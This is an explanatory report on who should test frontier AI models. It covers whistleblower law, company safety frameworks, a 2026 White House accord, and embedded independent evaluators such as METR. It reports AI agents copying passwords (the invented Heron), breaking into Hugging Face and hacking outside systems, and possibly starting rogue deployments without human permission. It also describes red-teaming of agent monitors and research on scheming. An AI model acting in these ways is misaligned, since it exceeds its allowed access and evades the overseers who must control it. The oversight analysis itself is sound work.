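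That seems to count against Bengio's appeal, since he is addressing the people whose departure most reduces safety work. But the effect depends on where they go. Ten experienced testers could transform an evaluator as small as METR, while their loss would make little difference to OpenAI, which has roughly 10,000 employees.

If Mara stays at Larkfield, she can rerun the password test tomorrow, while an outside evaluator would first need Larkfield's permission. If she persuades her manager to wait, she will have achieved more than most open letters do. But her presence may give Larkfield a reputation for care that it hasn't earned, and her pay gives her a reason not to notice. She should therefore ask herself which decisions her work has changed. If she can't name one after a couple of years, the argument for staying is weak.

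Reporting gives the evidence to somebody who can act on it, such as Larkfield's board or a public authority. It is more useful than a general warning because the recipient can check a specific claim about Heron. But Mara might be wrong, and even if she is right, the authority might have no power to delay the release.

Mara can refuse to sign the safety report without resigning. Someone else must then sign it and take responsibility. Refusal is more effective when many employees take part. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. However, Palantir took over the work, which illustrates the usual objection that another person or company will do the task. In Mara's case, even a short delay could allow enough time to finish the tests.

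She could take these options in order, first arguing for a delay, then refusing to sign if she loses the argument, then reporting what she found, and resigning only if nothing changes. If she resigned first, she would lose her access and, with it, the chance to try the other options.

### What professional duty and the law add

Mara can find some guidance in the *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, which the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, updated in 2018. It requires members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. They must first assess the situation carefully, because a misguided report can also do harm. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, as is largely the case with frontier models, they should keep reassessing it or not deploy it.

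The American National Society of Professional Engineers similarly requires its members to hold public safety "paramount". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority.

The codes differ in how they are enforced. A licensed civil engineer who signs off an unsafe bridge can lose the right to practise. Mara doesn't need a licence to test AI models. The ACM's strongest sanction is expulsion, and she may never have joined. The codes can help her explain a refusal but can't protect her job.

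*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, called for whistleblower protections. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wanted an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and freedom to speak publicly if that failed.

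California's SB 53 has granted part of this since January 2026. A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a danger, or punish them for doing so. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

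SB 53 leaves considerable gaps. "Covered" employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Mara qualifies, but an engineer on the training team who noticed the same thing might not. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so she would have to connect the copied passwords to a harm on that scale. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who disclose to a newspaper or refuse a task. A separate California law protects refusal, but only if the task itself would break the law.

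European protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it can protect public disclosure if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the directive deals with breaches of law, so it offers little to someone who thinks a legal release is reckless. In September 2026, ARI and its co-signatories were still asking the US Congress to consider whistleblower protections.

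### What the public wants

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

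The public was already worried about AI before the summer's letters and break-ins. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported a July 2023 poll, conducted for a think tank that favours caution, in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The questions and samples differ, so the polls don't show that concern fell, but they make it hard to argue that the 2026 calls created it.

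Demand for regulation also came first. In February and March, 65% of respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In May, 40% of voters told Fox News that federal action was "extremely" urgent, and another 37% said it was "very" urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

People are less sure who should act. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of voters picked the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry comes first only because the federal vote is split between Congress and the president, who together have 35%.

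CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted companies and government to share responsibility. They wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, which gives little support to Irreplaceable's call for a halt to all frontier development. A legislator can't learn from these answers whether to require testing, let a regulator block a release or only fund better tests. A voter who thinks AI is moving "too fast" might be worried about losing a job and have no view on tests of a model's hacking ability.

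### What the calls changed

A policy that follows a letter may have another cause. A better sign of the letter's influence is a detail in the policy that the letter asked for and that recent events would not have led to anyway.

The Humans First letter does poorly on this test, even though Trump signed an order two weeks later asking developers for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The White House was already weighing stronger oversight when the letter arrived, and the order's focus on hacking ability suggests that Mythos Preview prompted it. Bannon and his allies had also named bioweapons and market manipulation. Above all, they wanted mandatory approval, but the order gives the government no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates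 Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The letter may still have helped by making it easier for a Republican president to sign, but the order's text doesn't show whether it did.

OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the employees' statement, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google offered only a general commitment to safety, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The endorsements were a direct effect of the statement, but a small one in Anthropic's case, because the company had asked for a similar option in June.

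Fortune (2026) links the two companies' pauses in training partly to the statement. This is doubtful for OpenAI, because Altman had already described a partial halt by the day after publication, according to thezvi, and the Hugging Face break-in alone was reason enough for one. But drafts had been circulating among staff, so the statement could have added to the pressure.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with safety frameworks and an emergency shutdown power, appeared around the same time. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, describes it as essentially a federal version of the California and New York laws. Its sponsors are very unlikely to have drafted it in response to a statement that was only days old.

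In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It includes internal and external safety audits and leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord falls short of the pact the state lawmakers wanted, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

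 Amodei's essay, the break-ins and the coming election all fell in the same few weeks, so no single letter can claim the accord.

The 2024 employees' letter has a better claim to have influenced legislation than any of these. Its signatories asked for anonymous channels and protection from retaliation, and SB 53 provides both. The letter's influence is still uncertain, because Wiener had put whistleblower protections in an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. But insiders knew about the problem with confidentiality agreements and described it in enough detail for lawmakers to act. A hacking incident alone does not lead a legislature to write rules about such agreements.

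Irreplaceable has modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement drew about a million people to New York in June 1982 and won a non-binding resolution in the House of Representatives the next year, but it never achieved a freeze. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, hopes that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

The influence of these calls will be even harder to trace in the next Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, and the leading proposals include federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation, much as the September letter to the Senate requested. AP quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, as more hopeful than a year ago because the public is more engaged and states are passing laws. If Congress does require audits, the election and the break-ins will be a large part of the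 reason. Its treatment of state laws would be better evidence of influence, because lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should override them, and neither the break-ins nor the election result settles that question.

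## The view that developers should test their own models and decide on release

President Trump has told AI developers to police themselves, which mostly keeps the present arrangement. The six companies that signed an accord with him in September agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

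### The case for self-testing

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. It chose the training data, kept the model's snapshots and employs the people who built the safeguards, while an outsider often sees only a nearly finished version. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives some evidence that this knowledge matters. The company built an automated system to find jailbreaks in the filters that block help with biological weapons. It compared the system with the bug bounties it ran between April and September, which paid outsiders for jailbreaks, and concluded that the system did at least as well as all the participants together. Anthropic judged the results itself, and the comparison covered only one kind of safeguard.

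Developers also have the computing power to test models, and far more staff than any independent evaluator. They can test throughout training, when faults are easier to fix, and they don't have to send an unprotected model to people who might leak it.

Finally, developers suffer if a product fails, because customers leave and victims sue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

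Knowledge, staff and timing are good reasons for developers to run tests, but not for them to judge the results, because an outsider could set the passing mark and leave the testing to the developer. The case for letting developers decide on release therefore depends mostly on the claim that they will avoid bad releases because those releases would harm the developers themselves.

### How the safety frameworks work

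Eight of the 12 published safety frameworks include conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The procedure at the three best-known developers is roughly this:

1. The company chooses which severe risks to track.
2. For each risk it writes a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. One of Anthropic's is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
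3. Staff test the model during and after training and compare the results with the threshold.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the company adds safeguards and tests those too.
5. Senior people decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. The company publishes some of the evidence.

The details differ between Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

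| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four, two of them for weapons | "High" requires safeguards before release, "Critical" also during development | "Critical Capability Levels", with lower "Tracked" levels as an early warning |
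| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Main publications | Risk reports every three to six months, and system cards | System cards | Model cards and safety reports |

None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about hacking. This helps explain why its policy did not require it to hold back Mythos Preview.

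Some thresholds take a lot of judgement to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Suppose that each year developers normally use three times more computing power than the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Somebody must estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

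At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

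Outside review of a report is required if the trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticism.

Google DeepMind's governance body must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

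### Astra, from test to release

OpenAI applied its framework to a model called Astra in August 2026. Over a few days, internal tests showed large advances in coding and hacking. After considering these results and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

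"Critical" here means roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it rightly treated the lack of reassuring evidence as a reason for caution. Few outsiders could have reached and published a conclusion so quickly.

The framework then left the remaining steps to OpenAI. The company's internal safety group reviews the evidence and planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. By November, people outside the company were using Astra models, so OpenAI's leaders must have judged the safeguards sufficient. They may have been right, but the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

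Anthropic's management had made the opposite choice with Mythos Preview. In both cases, the outcome depended more on a few executives' judgement than on the written thresholds.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares all 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. They gave each company a percentage score on every criterion, and each of the 780 scores comes with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

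Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Better frameworks are therefore possible, since at least one company had already adopted each of these practices.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that combined the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance.

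These scores rate companies' written frameworks, so a careful company would score badly if its framework were vague, and a company could score well by promising things it never does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that scoring involves subjective judgement. They took their benchmark from earlier work that one of them had led, so a low score may partly reflect a disagreement about what belongs in a framework.

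Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, and Google DeepMind updated its framework in April. In May 2026, OpenAI still called its 2025 framework "the foundation" and added a separate document on its legal duties in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic would probably now score higher for its new rules on outside review but lower for moving away from fixed lists of safeguards.

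### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed an accord that builds on this system. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting, but neither company signed, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

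The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who discussed AI regulation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before and then circulated a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Huang helped bring in the others.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control that the accord's signatories promise. The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force on December 3 (CNA, 2026).

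| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by December 31, 2026, and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
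| Independent board committee | Receive reports and oversee the repairs | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, each company picks its own auditor because the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop shared standards, but for now each applies its own. They did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, to delay a release because of them, or to give auditors the employee-like access of an embedded assessment.

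Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to approve them. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

The signatories and Trump's advisers disagree about how much the accord settles. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. Members of Congress have already proposed bills that would replace voluntary promises.

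### Conflicts of interest

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough usually gain from releasing it. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, the testers did their job and better tests would not have helped.

Supporters reply that a company that causes a disaster has to pay for it, but it can't pay more than it has. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, would earn $300 million by releasing its model Heron two months early, with a 1% chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, which is more than the earnings. But if Larkfield is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. Larkfield can therefore expect to profit from early release even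 if courts hold it fully liable.

This objection is weaker for the largest developers. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it has much more to lose than Larkfield.

Companies can also separate the testers from the people who profit. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and shows complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object. These measures make it harder to hide a problem, but the chief executive still helps make the final decision.

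### Competitive pressure

A developer that delays a model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's earlier policy promised to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

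Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It makes no such commitment for a close race against careless rivals, although it would "strongly consider" a pause then too. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

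Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That argument is reasonable for any one company, but if every company accepts it, each can cite the others as its excuse while standards fall everywhere. Stelling and colleagues also raise this danger.

Anthropic doesn't think self-testing is the best long-term answer. It recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. So Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, tests its own models partly because nobody else has the authority to judge them.

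### The power to rewrite the rules

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so outsiders are being asked to trust the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly argues that the 2025 version of the framework commits OpenAI to little, because the sections on safeguards don't specify how certain the company must be that they work.

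Developers can fairly reply that tests go out of date quickly and that a rule written in 2023 might now measure the wrong thing. Some of Anthropic's revisions also made its policy stricter. In April it gave the trust power to demand outside reviews. But in July it stopped promising complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 people instead.

When a developer changes its framework, outsiders need to be able to tell whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Anthropic needs its board's approval for changes and publishes a log of them. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. California's SB 53 helps a little, because it allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own framework. But a company can avoid a violation by changing the framework first, as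 long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### The comparison with aircraft

Aircraft makers also check much of their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new design before airlines can fly it, but it has too few staff to examine every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do many of the checks on its behalf.

This resembles frontier AI in that the manufacturer has most of the expertise and the regulator depends on it. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its 2020 report, the House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to this fault in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.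 Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

The crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion. It had a strong financial incentive to prevent them and still failed, so fear of losses is not a reliable substitute for an outside check. Congress later let the FAA keep delegating to company employees, but required the agency to approve each of them and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

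The comparison fails because no American agency has a general power to approve AI models, so none can delegate that power to developers or withdraw it. The FAA writes the standards, chooses which checks to delegate and can take them back, while a frontier developer writes its own standard. Aircraft engineers can also draw on decades of crash investigations, whereas AI testers are often looking for abilities that no earlier model had. And nobody can recall an open-weight model the way the FAA can ground an aircraft after a crash.

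The aviation precedent therefore supports letting developers run tests to a standard someone else sets, but not letting them also set the standard and decide on release.

### Who carries the five duties

Under this view, the developer has all five responsibilities. It runs the tests, and if it has signed the accord, an outside auditor checks its controls. It sets the standard, perhaps together with its competitors, and its executives decide on release. It also pays for the staff, the computing power and the auditor.

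The most important duty here is to answer for harm, because the argument for trusting developers assumes that they will pay for their mistakes. Whether they will is still unsettled, so people who want developers to keep the release decision have a strong reason to support clear liability rules, and compulsory insurance for companies like Larkfield that could cause more damage than they can pay for.

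## The view that independent evaluators should do the testing

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own outside auditor and does not have to publish what the auditor finds. People who want independent evaluators to do the testing want organisations that gain nothing from a release to examine both the models and the companies, and to publish their findings.

One reason to use independent evaluators is that a developer shouldn't mark its own work. Brundage and colleagues add that publishing more documents wouldn't solve the problem, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. An outside expert can read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion, even one the company dislikes.

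In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger of AI automating AI research, partly by citing a survey on how people used its models. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. An employee who noticed the same flaws could have told a manager, but the public would probably not have heard about them.

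METR was less critical of the next report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's earlier criticism makes its agreement about the risk more credible.

### The main evaluators

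- METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how well models work without human help. It also reviews developers' risk reports and tests the systems that watch over their AI agents. In 2026 it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release. It also gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, according to METR.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal.
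- Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI agents that might misbehave, and has worked with METR inside OpenAI.
- SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.
- Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, is arranging to test Anthropic's models and try to defeat their safeguards.

### What each kind of scrutiny can see

Suppose outsiders want to know more about Heron, the invented model that sometimes copies passwords it comes across.

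Larkfield, Heron's developer, could let independent evaluators test the model through an interface, which is how most outside evaluations work. The evaluators connect to a snapshot of Heron over the internet, give it tasks with passwords within reach, and count how often it copies one. This measures how Heron behaves in the test, but not what it can reach on Larkfield's own network or whether anyone there would notice a theft. Testing a snapshot can also miss signs of a problem that appeared earlier in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Apollo Research suggesting that signs of scheming can grow during training and then disappear from view before the final version.

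An auditor would compare Larkfield's conduct with a standard, such as the company's own safety framework. If the framework promises a test for password theft before release, the auditor asks for the records, interviews the staff and reports whether Larkfield kept its promise. But the audit can't be more demanding than the standard, so if the framework doesn't mention password theft, Larkfield can pass even though Heron still copies passwords.

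In an embedded assessment, the evaluators work at Larkfield with roughly the same access as its own safety staff. They can have Heron copy a dummy password on the company's real network and see whether the monitoring catches it, whether the alert reaches a person, and how long that takes. They can also ask the engineers what worries them. The result may be out of date within weeks, since companies keep changing their models and the models' permissions. Employees may speak less freely when an evaluator is present.

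### How far current practice is from a full audit

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would require deep access to non-public information. The auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if it is never sold.

In January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and public products. Developers that gave assessors more access did so through private contracts, and could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what was published. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify, using four "AI Assurance Levels".

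- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and covers risks across the company.
- **Levels 3 and 4** take still less for granted. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

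The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. Even a company that passed at level 2 might have misled its auditors.

The researchers also propose accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Some of the researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that would get more work under this plan, but they are among the few people who know what such an audit would involve.

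In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own view, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against rules that thousands of companies share. Without such rules, an AI auditor might give a company's vague safety claim more authority than it deserves. This is a good reason to publish the evidence as well as the verdict, and to treat an early audit as an investigation, not a test that a company can pass.

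### Putting evaluators inside the company

Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers use AI internally, because outsiders can see little of it. A company's own AI agents sometimes work under fewer restrictions than the agents its customers use. The paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, model alignment | All three at least |
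| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous presence, with special investigations after serious incidents or big changes |
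| What are the terms? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

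A developer that decides when evaluators come may invite them when it expects good results. An exit clause, which lets a developer block findings after seeing them, might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would then see mostly the assessments that went well. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep editorial control. Developers could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad, and evaluators would tell readers whether a removal affects the conclusions.

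Evaluators should get any additional information they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Developers should also publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they will adopt, by when, and why they reject the rest. Otherwise, a company could host evaluators for years and ignore their recommendations.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Evaluators could rotate between companies, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works. A quicker safeguard is to have colleagues who have never worked at the company review the findings.

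### Inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses

Other industries have long had inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear plant. US bank supervisors keep a permanent presence in banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Meat companies can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is there. Inspectors also make unannounced visits to food and drug factories and to nuclear sites under international safeguards, which lets them see how a site runs when it hasn't prepared for an inspection.

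These industries also have ways to protect the secrets that inspectors see. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. AI developers could copy both arrangements without new technology.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its evaluators to resident bank inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against the company, because Anthropic gets six people while large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of examined practice.

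The difference in authority is even bigger. A nuclear plant can't choose its inspectors or send them home, and a meat plant stops work if the inspector leaves. An AI developer invites its evaluators and negotiates what they may see and publish. The precedents are therefore good evidence that a company can host inspectors without losing its secrets, but weak evidence that voluntary inspection would restrain an unwilling company.

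### The two pilots

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. This is good evidence that an outsider can quickly find problems that insiders have missed, but weak evidence about Anthropic's safety overall, because the exercise covered only some of the monitoring. METR's public account also doesn't describe a formal procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix something.

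The second pilot investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI in July and August to do the work. They planned to stay two days but stayed six to clear up questions and get more complete records. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, far too much for a small team to read. They gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

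The investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and some of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, apart from an agreed description of its scope and terms. The investigators disclosed these limits, so readers can at least take them into account when judging the findings.

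METR reported in October that, in a later exercise, one employee from each of the two evaluators spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and again found new vulnerabilities. Such vulnerabilities were therefore not limited to Anthropic's software.

METR has also compared several companies without sending people to all of them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire and shared non-public information, and none of them could veto the report. METR looked at whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do so. The published version omits some supporting context and doesn't mark every omission.

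### The promises to host more

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators in. Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella expressed general support, but their statements don't commit their companies to anything.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic later became more open, announcing on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams. The METR employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

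Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. METR, the only one in the highest tier, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined removals, and METR may criticise these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar publication rights but less access. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

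SecureBio's work requires care because a detailed report on biological weapons could help someone make one. But Anthropic could remove the dangerous details without controlling whether SecureBio may publish its conclusion. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and should hold no shares in the company they assess. These requirements are sensible, but Anthropic still decides who meets them.

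### How much an outsider may publish

METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was a hard test of publication rights. It began in August, before the embedded team arrived, under separate terms. For about 11 weeks, METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

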